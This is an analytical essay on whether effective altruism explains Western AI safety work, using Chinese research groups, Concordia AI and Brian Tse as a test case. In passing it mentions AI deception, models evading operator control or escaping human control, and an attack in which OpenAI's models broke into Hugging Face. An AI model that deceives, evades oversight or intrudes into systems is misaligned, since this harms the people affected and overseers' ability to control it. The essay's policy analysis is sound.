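# Organizations linked to effective altruism and Chinese AI researchers: what the contact led to

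## The claim that effective altruism explains Western safety work, and how China can test it

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that began around 2010. Its members try to do the most good they can with their money and working time. Early members spent much of their effort comparing charities by results. Many later turned to risks that could end civilization, reasoning that the stakes were enormous and hardly anyone was working on them, so one more researcher or grant might matter a great deal. A catastrophe from very capable AI became one of their top priorities.

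The EA explanation is the claim that Western AI developers do more work than Chinese ones on the severe dangers of advanced AI largely because effective altruists supplied people, ideas and money. The history behind this claim is fairly well documented. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace the early ideas to two small research groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. AI companies still use these groups' vocabulary, such as "alignment" and "corrigibility". The people included Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who each led OpenAI's safety team. Amodei later left to start the rival company Anthropic, and Christiano left to start a research non-profit. Most of the money came from the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which had granted $330 million for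 work on AI risk by 2023.

Both research groups are older than effective altruism. Transhumanists and the "rationalist" bloggers around Eliezer Yudkowsky were writing about dangerous AI before anyone called themselves an effective altruist. So the claim must either use "effective altruism" for a wider circle of people than the name suggests, or refer to what the movement added from roughly 2015 on, when its donors and researchers became central to the field.

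The claim also implies that Western companies would have done less safety work without effective altruists. Effective altruists judge their own grants in the same way, by asking what would have happened without them. Campos and Schiff give the example of Alice, who gets a grant for research that ten other teams are already pursuing, so the grant achieves much less than her published results suggest. They also report that defenders of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI answer critics by arguing that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere. Perhaps Western companies would likewise have hired safety researchers anyway, once their models became capable enough to frighten them. We can't observe how OpenAI would have developed without effective altruists, so a second country offers a useful comparison.

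### The gap to explain

*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) judged China's safety field "far less mature" than America's. It found that no Chinese company had fulfilled the commitments on severe risks that it signed at the 2024 Seoul summit, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too. In July 2026 the host of the technology podcast The Cognitive Revolution spent two weeks in China and, in the episode *Nathan Goes to China*, still rated Chinese safeguards below the best American ones. He attributed most of the difference to OpenAI and Anthropic, and said the other American companies look much like the Chinese ones.

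His last point, if right, would support the EA explanation. (Anthropic sponsors the podcast, though he cites two outside assessments for the ranking.) If the gap lies mainly between two companies and everyone else, who founded and staffed those companies explains it much better than national culture does. But the same two companies also lead on capability, so the gap may exist simply because they encountered dangerous models first.

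### Frontier safety, content security and *anquan*

Frontier safety is work on severe harms from the most capable AI systems: help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and loss of human control. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case from 2025, when several companies added safeguards to new models because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

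Content security means keeping what an AI system produces within Chinese law and political limits. The clearest example is the national standard for generative AI services, in force since November 2025. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has translated it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). An appendix lists 31 risks, starting with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system, and later including discrimination, breach of copyright and invasion of privacy. No item names biological weapons or loss of control over AI. At least 90 percent of a provider's sampled outputs must be free of all 31 risks. The suggested test uses at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 for each of the others.

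Chinese uses the same word for both kinds of work, *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". The standard's official English title has "security requirements", while the Georgetown translation has "safety requirements", so an English reader could think the two titles refer to different kinds of rules. Some specialists preserve the ambiguity by using both words, as Jeffrey Ding's newsletter *ChinAI #351* does with "AI Safety/Security" in the title of a translated report.

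The ambiguity has already led to a public disagreement. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a set of *anquan* commitments, which Elmgren and his co-authors think closely mirror the Seoul promises. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against reading them as a sign of shared worry about catastrophe, since 10 of the 17 companies had also contributed to the national standard, where political security comes first. It also reports asking three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programs. Two named none, and the third recommended some along with praise for government work in the region. This is good evidence that the companies practice content security, but weaker evidence that they do nothing else, because a company can censor its chatbot and also test whether it gives users help with pathogens.

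Counting safety tests and standards is harder still. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese bodies that resemble the American and British AI safety institutes, describes a government-linked test suite that covers gender bias and "public order and morality" but also checks for "anti-human inclinations" and for AI systems that appeal for rights. A count of frontier-safety tests could reasonably include or exclude this suite. The survey also describes a technical standard whose early draft mentioned "long-term risks", among them AI deception and biological weapons. When officials began turning that document into a national standard, their first draft had no such passage, but the standard would still add one to a count of Chinese *anquan* standards.

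In its newsletter *AI Safety in China #21*, Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that promotes AI safety, similarly described the final version of China's first national AI security standards as concerned with current harms rather than emerging frontier risks.

### Why China is a useful test

A comparison country needs developers whose models are capable enough to raise the same dangers, and China has such developers. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, evaluated GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June 2026, and rated its overall capability as equal to that of an OpenAI model from December 2025. GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models in the comparison. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with powerful systems whose weights anyone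 can download.

For China to test the claim, it must also lack the supposed cause. It has few effective altruists and little of their money, though the evidence for this is not strong. *How Good Would a CCP-Dominated AI Future Be?*, a post on the movement's online forum, says that effective altruism is far more prominent in the West, but only as an impression. The Cognitive Revolution's host noticed that China lacks the kind of non-profit that lets a few people in America with an unpopular idea persuade one wealthy patron and pursue it for a decade. He thinks nearly all of the Western safety field came from such non-profits. In China he found professors doing the equivalent work as part of ordinary university careers.

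Comparing groups within China tests the claim better than comparing the two countries, which differ in too many ways besides the presence of effective altruists. For instance, the Chinese government reviews AI services before launch, and Chinese companies release more of their strongest models openly. Groups within China share a government and a research culture. Since about 2020, a few organizations with documented ties to effective altruism, including Concordia AI, have worked with some Chinese research groups and companies but not others. A group counts as "reached" if there is a record of contact: a signed statement, a joint paper, a co-hosted event or formal advice.

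If the EA explanation is right, and if what effective altruists did in the West can also work in China, three things should follow:

- Safety work at reached groups should grow after the contact. Growth that began two years earlier needs some other cause.
- It should grow more where the contact was closer. A laboratory that wrote a risk framework together with a linked organization should change more than a department where one professor signed one statement.
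- It should grow in the topics that the linked organizations promote, such as loss of control and biological misuse, and less in topics that Chinese companies had commercial or legal reasons to study anyway, such as false answers or forbidden content.

The prediction about topics is probably the most informative. A general boom in AI research would increase the number of safety papers of every kind, so a rise in papers on deceptive models in particular would need a more specific cause. That cause could still be Chinese researchers reading foreign papers, without any contact from a linked organization.

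### What could mislead

The most obvious worry is selection, because an organization that wants to discuss catastrophic risk in Beijing will call on the professors who already talk about it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) dates Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, so there were sympathetic people to call on before most of the contact took place. If those scientists later published more about safety, they might have done so without the contact.

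A second difficulty is that other events in the same period could also explain the safety work. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave researchers everywhere a reason to study the behavior of large language models. The models then became more capable, and their dangers became easier to demonstrate in a laboratory. State policy also changed. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, specialists call Xi's July 2026 speech his first known mention of loss-of-control risk specific to AI, but doubt that he meant what foreign safety researchers mean by it. A Chinese university has reason to respond to such a speech whether or not it has had contact with effective altruists.

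Much of the data on Chinese safety research comes from Concordia AI, which exists to encourage that research and has reason to want it to grow. Its *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reported nearly 15 frontier-safety papers a month over six months, up from an average of 6 over the previous seven months. Concordia AI published the dataset and the selection rule, so outsiders can check them. The rule admits only papers on large models or on AI for scientific research. A group that moved from studying attacks on small image classifiers to studying language models would therefore enter the count without becoming any more worried about catastrophe. The rule also admits work on watermarks and fake-image detection, which is only distantly related to risks such as biological weapons. The series starts in April 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so it cannot show what Chinese researchers were doing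 before then.

The growth estimate also depends on the starting point. The Cognitive Revolution, using Concordia AI's database, gives a couple of papers a month in 2023 and 50 to 60 by mid-2026. Output therefore grew at least 25-fold if the starting point is two papers a month, or about ninefold if it is the six a month in Concordia AI's 2024 report. Fully independent sources are scarce. Even the *International AI Safety Report* has a Concordia AI employee among its more than 30 writers.

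Invented numbers can show how the comparison inside China is supposed to work. Suppose that reached groups published 4 frontier-safety papers in the year before contact and 16 in a later year, while the other groups went from 2 to 8. Both sets of groups grew fourfold, so on these figures contact explains none of the growth, even though the reached groups added twice as many papers.

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that the other groups had grown only from 2 papers to 3. At that rate, the reached groups would have published 6 papers instead of 16. Contact could explain the other 10, but so could selection, because the organizations may have picked groups that were about to expand. Earlier figures would help. If the reached groups had already grown from 1 paper to 4 in the period before contact, their later fourfold growth only continued a trend.

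The comparison can also understate what the ideas did. If groups without any recorded contact absorb the same ideas from the internet, they will grow too, and will differ less from the groups that were reached. *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes a researcher training AI agents whose team took some of its cues on safety from METR, a Californian organization that tests AI models. The Cognitive Revolution's host heard of a large Chinese technology company with software that produces a daily report on the American safety debate.

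### Ideas, standing and money

Leakage of this kind affects ideas much more than standing or money, the other things that contact can deliver. Once someone has published a concept, a test or a research question, others can easily copy it. Standing is the respectability that a scientist gains from signing a statement beside famous colleagues or advising an official body, and it can't be acquired by downloading a paper. It could matter a good deal to a Chinese professor, whose career depends on a university and who may hesitate to raise a subject that colleagues consider science fiction. Money pays for salaries, computers and students' time, and in the West, by Campos and Schiff's account, it also paid for fellowships, conferences and new organizations.

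Western researchers got all three, which makes it hard to say which one mattered. A Chinese group may get only one or two. If a laboratory's scientists sign a joint statement, receive no grant and publish nothing new on safety, that is evidence that standing alone does not lead to research, but it doesn't show whether $330 million would have made a difference. If Chinese safety work grew strongly without grants from effective altruists, their money would look less necessary than the EA explanation implies, unless the Chinese state was paying for the same salaries and computers.

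## Four views of what the contact achieved

Most writing about AI safety in China is not about effective altruism, so readers have to infer what it implies for the EA explanation. Writers disagree about whether China takes the dangers seriously and, if so, why. Some credit contact with foreign scientists. Others think Chinese scientists were already concerned and mostly gained a platform. A third view is that money and rules matter more than beliefs, and a fourth is that China's leaders are worried about something else. These views overlap. For example, a professor in Beijing may have worried about AI for years, gained an audience at home by signing a statement abroad, and still lack the money to hire a student.

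### Contact spread the concern and helped build institutions

Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu who now teaches at Tsinghua University, makes the most direct claim that the contact had an effect. He said many governments, "including China", had used the joint statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) as a reference when writing policies and regulations. Chinese and Western scientists sign these statements on AI risk at IDAIS meetings, and Zhang helped convene the one held in Venice in September 2024. His remark appears in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, an announcement by the research non-profit FAR.AI, which at the time housed the meeting's organizer, the Safe AI Forum.

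If Zhang is right, a linked organization has influenced Chinese state policy fairly directly, because officials borrowed from a text that scientists had agreed on. But he was praising a project he helped to lead, on the website of the non-profit that housed it, and he named no regulation. A resemblance between a statement and a later Chinese rule wouldn't prove influence either. For example, the Venice statement asks for registration of AI models, but China was already making companies register AI services, largely to control what those services produced.

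In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) make a broader argument that does not credit any single organization. They draw on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents to trace the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. They conclude that ideas about AI safety can spread from one political system to another without a formal international institution.

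The route they describe begins in May 2023, when Chinese academics and business leaders were among those who signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, published by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. That October some of China's best-known AI scientists signed an open letter with Western colleagues in Oxford, and in November China took part in a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park. Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes there, which gave Chinese experts a model to copy. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panelists were enthusiastic about having an institute of their own when they replied to the US-based scientist Max Tegmark. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete to become that institute, until CnAISDA made its debut in Paris in February 2025.

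Singer and his co-authors see the same process in the commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. At the Seoul summit that May, AI developers had promised to set risk thresholds at which they would take protective measures. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company to sign at the time, but a Chinese industry alliance later produced a domestic version. Singer and his co-authors think such ideas spread to China when they suit the country's own interests, so they advise foreigners to spend less effort on formal agreements and more on creating conditions in which Chinese institutions can adopt shared technical concerns for themselves.

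*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) offers some support for this. Sheehan writes that frontier-safety research has deep roots in the United States and is newer in China, and that China's policy community has no trouble adapting good American ideas. He thinks one of the most valuable things to share would be methods of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade its operator's control. But he expects each government to make the most important decisions based on its own interests. Contact could therefore improve the tools available to China without making its government willing to use them.

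None of these writers is assessing effective altruism. If they are right, its defenders can argue that ideas and standing had an effect in China even without much money. But the linked organizations play only small parts in Singer and colleagues' history. IDAIS appears mainly as a place where prominent scientists signed warnings, and Concordia AI as a convener of discussions and the employer of one writer of the *International AI Safety Report*. The turning point is the Bletchley summit, which the British government organized. Crediting effective altruism with the summit would require separate evidence that effective altruists put extreme risks on the British agenda.

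### Chinese scientists were already concerned and gained a platform

Singer and colleagues also provide much of the evidence for the opposite view, that the organizations found people who already had ideas of their own and gave them foreign colleagues and a public platform. Their title credits Chinese thinkers with building the institute. Two years before the joint statements of 2023, they note, the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms that included a call to keep AI under human control at all times. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua policy scholar who chaired the advisory body behind those norms, later signed two IDAIS statements.

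Ordinary scientific work may explain much of the rest of the growth in Chinese AI safety research. Singer and colleagues describe a noticeable rise in Chinese technical work on safety by 2023, citing surveys of alignment (methods for keeping AI systems in line with what people intend) and SALAD-Bench, a set of tests that covers help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Language model researchers have professional reasons to write such papers, whether or not they have been invited to a dialogue.

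However, the same history can support either side. Singer and colleagues describe ideas as "organically developing" in China and also as "international-borne". Both descriptions could be accurate if the worry that people might lose control of AI arose in China, while practical measures, such as a safety institute or a risk threshold, came from abroad. Singer and colleagues also write that including senior Chinese figures at Bletchley and in the extinction statement "legitimized" AI safety as a possible policy priority. Scientists who were already worried may have lacked that legitimacy. Early concern is therefore good evidence that contact did not create the worry, but much weaker evidence that contact added nothing.

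Brian Tse, the founder and chief executive of Concordia AI, presents Chinese concern about AI safety as well established. In August 2025, Time published his *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, a reply to Americans who argue that the United States shouldn't slow down for AI safety because China ignores it. He points to a study session of the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025, where Xi Jinping warned of "unprecedented" risks, and to a national emergency plan that lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. China had also issued more national AI standards in half a year than in the previous three years. He argues that Chinese leaders see safety as a condition of moving fast, just as a driver needs reliable brakes to accelerate with confidence.

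Some of this evidence is about *anquan* in the broad sense. Tse cites the removal of more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market and the safety assessments that companies must pass before launching a generative AI service. Singer and colleagues describe those assessments as focused primarily on politically sensitive content. The article's date also weakens it as evidence against the EA explanation. By August 2025, linked organizations had been working in China for about five years, so the seriousness that Tse describes might be partly their doing. Tse wasn't trying to separate their influence from domestic causes and, as the founder of an organization that works in Beijing, may prefer to present the concern as China's own.

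He has since put the point more carefully, saying in CNA's September 2026 news report *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to frame and rank them. A column that Jewish World Review reprinted that month also concluded that the challenge is no longer to convince China to take the risks seriously, but it drew on Concordia AI's annual report, so it isn't an independent second opinion.

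If Chinese scientists came to worry about AI without help from effective altruists, this would count against the EA explanation in the West as well as in China, because American and British researchers could presumably have done the same. But showing that they had no help requires more than showing that they were worried before Concordia AI contacted them. A Chinese professor who became worried by reading books from Oxford and California was still influenced by the movement's ideas, even without contact with a linked organization.

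### Money, rules and incentives decide how much work gets done

An October 2026 essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk argues that the main bottleneck to AI safety work in China is "not ideological but material". It rejects both the claim that Chinese people are indifferent to AI risk and the claim that China has been won over. Its writer met many talented people in Beijing who would have loved to work on AI safety full-time, but a Chinese graduate who cares about the subject still has to find a "real" job eventually. Worrying about AI can be a well-paid career in San Francisco, Washington or London, but the essay calls it "more of a hobby" in China.

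Of the sources for the four views, only the ChinaTalk essay directly discusses Coefficient Giving, the movement's main AI donor. It says one or two Chinese billionaires could finance a sizable field, and attributes the lack of a Chinese equivalent mostly to laws that restrict independent charities and foreign money. The essay estimates that Western philanthropy for AI safety totals $250 million to $600 million a year, and finds almost nothing comparable for independent groups in China.

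Most of the work therefore falls to the state and to institutions it backs, where safety competes with other tasks. Two of these research centers, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Shanghai AI Laboratory, also build models. ChinaTalk considers their safety work valuable but thinks this reliance on the state affects what people study. Like The Cognitive Revolution's host, its writer values America's small non-profits as places to pursue unpopular ideas, and thinks a more hierarchical, state-centered system leaves less room for such ideas. If this is right, Chinese safety research should do best on topics that officials already recognize, whatever the linked organizations promote.

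For a Chinese developer, the most immediate danger is usually breaking the rules on political content, which can jeopardize its business, according to Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*. NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'* reports that no Chinese law requires a company to test whether its model would help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A manager with a fixed budget therefore has an obvious reason to pay for the political tests first. But NDTV also cites a Concordia AI count in which five of China's ten leading AI companies reported results of safety evaluations between June 2025 and May 2026. Some of them may have been testing for reasons other than legal duty, though the count as reported doesn't separate weapons tests from other safety tests.

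This view supports the part of the EA explanation about money but weakens the part about ideas. Even if Concordia AI persuaded every AI professor in Beijing, the amount of safety work might hardly change until someone paid for it. That conclusion goes a little beyond ChinaTalk, which explains a funding shortage but doesn't judge what persuasion achieved.

Material and ideological causes also overlap. Western donors gave money because they had come to believe that AI might be catastrophic. ChinaTalk partly concedes this when it imagines a Chinese billionaire or two "getting really into AI safety", since somebody would have to persuade them. The essay also reports that technical safety research in China continues to grow, so the lack of philanthropic money has not prevented all growth. The shortage may explain why China has few independent safety organizations better than it explains how many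 papers its universities publish.

### Chinese leaders worry about different things

Kyle Chan, Kendra Schaefer and Channing Lee all wrote or spoke in September and early October 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together. China's foreign ministry dismissed such talk as "fearmongering". The three analysts disagree with Americans who saw this as proof that China doesn't care about AI risk, but they don't think China shares the American worry either.

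*China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) starts its explanation with computing power. American companies are racing to use AI systems to build better AI systems, and many people who work there expect this loop to escape human control before long. Chinese companies are working on the same thing, but because they have fewer chips and are progressing more slowly, they believe the critical moment is a long way off. Policymakers seem to agree. For now, Chinese officials worry more about faked videos of leaders, chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan, and users who become dependent on AI companions.

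Lee, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American organization, says the debate in China is between control and speed, while Americans argue over safety and speed. Her best evidence is a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, which lists six kinds of AI risk. Chen began with political security and the danger that hostile forces would use synthetic video to stir up unrest. His remedies included stronger Party leadership and tighter governance of data and online information, but he did not propose slower development. Lee acknowledges that China also has a community concerned with frontier risks, including academics and Shanghai AI Laboratory, but this community appears to have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries.

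Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, fits this group only in part. On the Trivium China Podcast, she argued that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept the premise that its own progress is the problem. That view is mainly an objection to letting American companies decide how fast China may advance, and someone who holds it can still want strict tests for biological weapons.

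All three mostly explain what China fears. Other sources better support the further claim that international safety talk largely serves diplomacy. Singer and colleagues judge that the government's backing of CnAISDA "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". They also note that the association's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order. Wong, in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, describes political and reputational rewards, especially in developing countries, from a series of Chinese proposals on AI governance between 2023 and 2025. Those are government initiatives, though, and a state can gain prestige from a scientist's warning even when the scientist is sincere.

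China Media Project, which warned about the companies' commitments, raises the same doubt about optimists such as Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". It adds that two scientists who worked on China's content-heavy AI standard had also written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. China Media Project reads this as a sign that the standard reflects what China really means by safety. The overlap could equally show that the same scientists do both kinds of work.

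Neither Chan nor Lee claims that frontier risks are absent from Chinese policy. Chan sees "limited signs" of growing concern and connects them with the April 2026 announcement of Anthropic's Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and the July attack in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to a commentary on the website of Tsinghua CISS, a university center that takes part in dialogues with American think tanks, DeepSeek's chief executive and a co-founder of Z.ai have lately spoken in public about human-level AI and the need for safety evaluation. That qualifies Chan's picture of Chinese founders, although the center has an interest in finding common ground. Sheehan (2024) reached an intermediate judgment in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, concluding that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied to geopolitical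 competition.

Chan's explanation and the EA explanation give competing reasons why American AI companies talk about losing control of AI and Chinese ones mostly don't. Chan thinks the difference arises because the Americans have more computing power and believe they are closer to the danger. A defender of the EA explanation would say that effective altruists helped to staff the American companies and brought the worry with them. If Chan is right, concern should rise across China as its models improve and accidents accumulate, even in groups that no linked organization has contacted.

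Contact may even do harm. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, whose blog post went viral in September 2026. Liu expects AI with superhuman abilities, but his fear is that Anthropic or OpenAI will control it, and he chose DeepSeek because it gives its models away. ChinaTalk argues that the Chinese researchers in closest touch with the American AI community are beginning to think that anti-Chinese ideology is that community's only motive. If that belief spreads, Chinese scientists could find it harder to repeat warnings about AI that sound like Anthropic's, and introductions from an organization with ties to the same American circles could become less useful.

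### Where the views part

Five questions separate these positions:

- How closely are the organizations tied to effective altruism? Contact might have changed a great deal in China and still reveal little about the movement, if the people who arranged it had only loose connections to it.
- What did their meetings produce? Zhang's claim implies that Chinese officials used the statements when they wrote rules. If the talk mainly served diplomacy, the results should consist of signatures, invitations and speeches to foreigners.
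- Did concern come first? The answer needs dated evidence from before the first contact, person by person where possible, because a group's record can hide one worried professor among many indifferent ones.
- Did research and company practice change afterwards? A rise in published papers would fit nearly all of these views. A company that delayed a release, or paid for tests that no regulator required, would be harder to explain as diplomacy.
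- Do the state and money explain the pattern better? If well-funded state laboratories expanded their safety work at the same rate with or without contact, the EA explanation would lose most of its support in China. If two laboratories with similar funding diverged after only one of them worked with a linked organization, it would gain some.

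## Concordia AI and similar organizations, and how closely each is tied to effective altruism

Concordia AI is a social enterprise that pursues a public goal and also takes consulting fees. It works on frontier AI safety with Chinese laboratories, companies and official bodies. Its clearest tie to effective altruism is its founder, Brian Tse. The other organizations' ties are looser or less well documented.

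### Brian Tse's career

Tse described his career in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a 2025 podcast interview. About ten years earlier he was at Tsinghua University and a hardware start-up, and the success of the Go-playing program AlphaGo made him curious about how societies should govern AI. He moved to Britain and became an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at Oxford. Around 2019 he advised OpenAI on how to release GPT-2, an early language model. Back in Beijing, he did some work with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and founded his own organization around the same time, first called Concordia Consulting. SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a biography for a Singapore government conference, adds that he was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety.

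When the podcast's host asked about his background, Tse didn't mention a guide he had co-written, which is some of the best evidence of his ties to effective altruism. 80,000 Hours, the main career-advice organization for effective altruists, published *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks* in 2018 for people who might specialize in China, and credits it to Benjamin Todd and Brian Tse. They wrote that organizations working on AI risk struggled to find people who knew both effective altruism and China well, or who had contacts among Chinese experts. Tse soon ran an organization that could supply such contacts.

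In 2019 Tse gave a talk that the movement published on its website, with an introduction describing him as a policy affiliate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He suggested that Chinese and Western laboratories work together on safety research. When an audience member asked how anyone could make progress in China without the Communist Party, Tse replied that government involvement wasn't necessarily bad. He would have been happy with an officially supported safety conference at Tsinghua University. Concordia AI has since worked in much this way, through universities and bodies that the state already trusts.

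Nathan Labenz, who now hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, moderated that talk, and he and Tse had met by 2018. His podcast is one of the few outside sources on Chinese safety work. His observations may still be accurate, but they are less independent of Concordia AI than they appear.

Tse's work with BAAI also makes it harder to separate Chinese ideas from imported ones. In the 2019 talk, he praised the Beijing AI Principles as China's most significant contribution to avoiding a dangerous race to build AI. In the 2025 interview, he said he had worked with BAAI on one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution, probably the Beijing AI Principles. If so, someone with close ties to effective altruism helped write a text that might otherwise look like evidence of purely Chinese concern. How much he contributed is unclear.

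### Whether to promote effective altruism in China

Todd, who wrote the 2018 guide with Tse, was also the best-known advocate of going slowly. He had spent almost a year in China and attended a retreat in Hong Kong about effective altruism there. In March 2018 he argued in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* that the movement should put off most translation and avoid mass publicity.

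He worried most that first impressions are hard to reverse. Many people in Britain and America still believed that 80,000 Hours mainly told graduates to earn a lot and give it away, although it had said many times that this was usually not the best option. A similar misunderstanding in China could last for years, and the authorities might also censor the material.

Some of effective altruism's terms were hard to translate into Chinese. The movement's first Chinese name, 有效利他主义, implied a great deal of self-sacrifice, sounded foreign and resembled the name of a political ideology, which officials might dislike. One possible translation of "existential risk" was very close to the name of a computer game. The movement's favorite example, giving to charities in Africa, was also unsuited to China, because Chinese donors rarely give abroad and foreign non-profits are not allowed to raise funds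 in the country.

Todd proposed finding a small number of people with relevant expertise and talking to them in person. They could build something local inspired by effective altruism, perhaps quoting the ancient philosopher Mozi on universal concern instead of the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. They would produce written material once they had a community of about 100 people to test it on.

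Some effective altruists who replied were less cautious. One pointed out that most of these arguments were against mass publicity, while small groups needed texts in their own language to hold discussions. But a member of the movement's German-speaking organization strongly agreed with Todd. The organization had translated introductory books early, and years later the German press still treated effective altruism as charitable giving plus Singer's views on infanticide.

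The advice seems to have had an effect, though nobody has measured it. In a 2023 forum thread, *Question about contacting EAs in China*, a commenter said that Todd's caution had delayed most translation into Chinese for many years. *Working on global priorities and outreach in China*, by gpcn, still advised against broad publicity but reported Chinese editions of *Human Compatible*, by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and *The Precipice*, by Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped found the movement. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy advertised for bilingual people to translate material on AI safety and effective altruism, although the notice's title did not mention Chinese.

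By then some members wanted to promote AI safety without promoting the movement. In *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?*, a question posted on the movement's forum that same month, jskatt objected to a proposal to translate general effective-altruist ideas. The proposal had won a competition run by the FTX Future Fund, a large donor at the time. jskatt argued that a Chinese student who started from those ideas would have to accept several further arguments before reaching AI safety, and would then find few places in China to learn about it. jskatt thought it was quicker to explain why AI might be dangerous, because people could follow that explanation without learning the movement's vocabulary or wanting to do as much good as possible.

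Others thought the connection was doing harm. The LessWrong post *AI Safety in China*, unrelated to Concordia AI's newsletter of the same name, called effective altruism a "toxic brand" there and blamed the idea of altruism itself. Its author guessed that only 10 to 20 people in China had jobs in AI safety, most of them expatriates and most of them effective altruists. *My assessment of the Chinese AI safety*, also on LessWrong, urged the field to separate itself from the movement as quickly as possible, arguing that Chinese people would listen to warnings about AI without it. The two posts are too similar to count as independent opinions, and neither includes a survey. If the guess about jobs was roughly right, though, most of the people trying to build the field in China were effective altruists, even if the movement's name made their work harder.

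Concordia AI describes its work without mentioning effective altruism. In the 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, it stated its aim as AI that is safe and "aligned with global interests". The biography on GovAI's *Brian Tse* page doesn't mention effective altruism either. A Chinese professor could therefore work with Concordia AI for years without hearing of effective altruism. The omissions could be a result of the 2018 advice, but there is no direct evidence for that, and professional biographies normally list jobs and committees anyway.

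The debate also affects the comparison between China and the West, since China has few effective altruists partly because influential members of the movement chose not to recruit there. They preferred a handful of specialists, and 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance* still encourages people to become one. So the movement did have a small influence in China, mostly through experts and under other names.

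### From translated lectures to official committees

Concordia at first brought Western alignment research to Chinese audiences with little adaptation. One of its analysts said it had just finished China's first lecture series on AI alignment. The speakers were Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI; the alignment researchers Rohin Shah, Jacob Steinhardt and David Krueger; Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute; and Brian Christian, who wrote a popular book on alignment. Concordia also translated some English works on alignment to advertise the lectures.

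The analyst gave no attendance figures, but had described what Concordia thought was missing in a February 2022 talk. The analyst said that many Chinese safety researchers worked on robustness (keeping a system reliable when someone tampers with its input) and interpretability (finding out what happens inside it), but fewer worked on goal specification (telling a system what people actually want). If the lectures changed what Chinese researchers studied, work on goal specification should have grown faster than work on the other two topics.

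Concordia AI then started a fellowship in AI safety and alignment, which it described as China's first. In June 2023 it co-hosted a full day on the subject at BAAI's annual conference. The conference probably helped a professor's standing more than the fellowship did, because BAAI, a prominent Chinese laboratory, had put alignment on its own program.

The organization was also becoming a source of information for foreigners. Tse handed out the first edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Concordia AI briefed more than a dozen organizations on it, including Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, had over 700 subscribers by May 2024, among them people in AI laboratories and governments. Concordia AI has continued to publish the report annually, with a 2026 edition in July,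 and to hold public events. The newsletter advertised a forum on frontier and agentic AI safety at that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai, the first of the conferences that Xi Jinping attended.

Concordia AI says it was one of ten academic and civil society organizations invited to the Seoul summit in May 2024. Tse told the ministers' session that countries should agree on red lines for AI, test for early signs that a system was approaching one, and prepare a response in advance. He cited as one model the recent IDAIS meeting in Beijing, which the Safe AI Forum had organized. Concordia AI was thus presenting the work of another organization in the same small field to governments as an international consensus. The scientists who signed did agree, but the two organizations weren't independent voices for that consensus.

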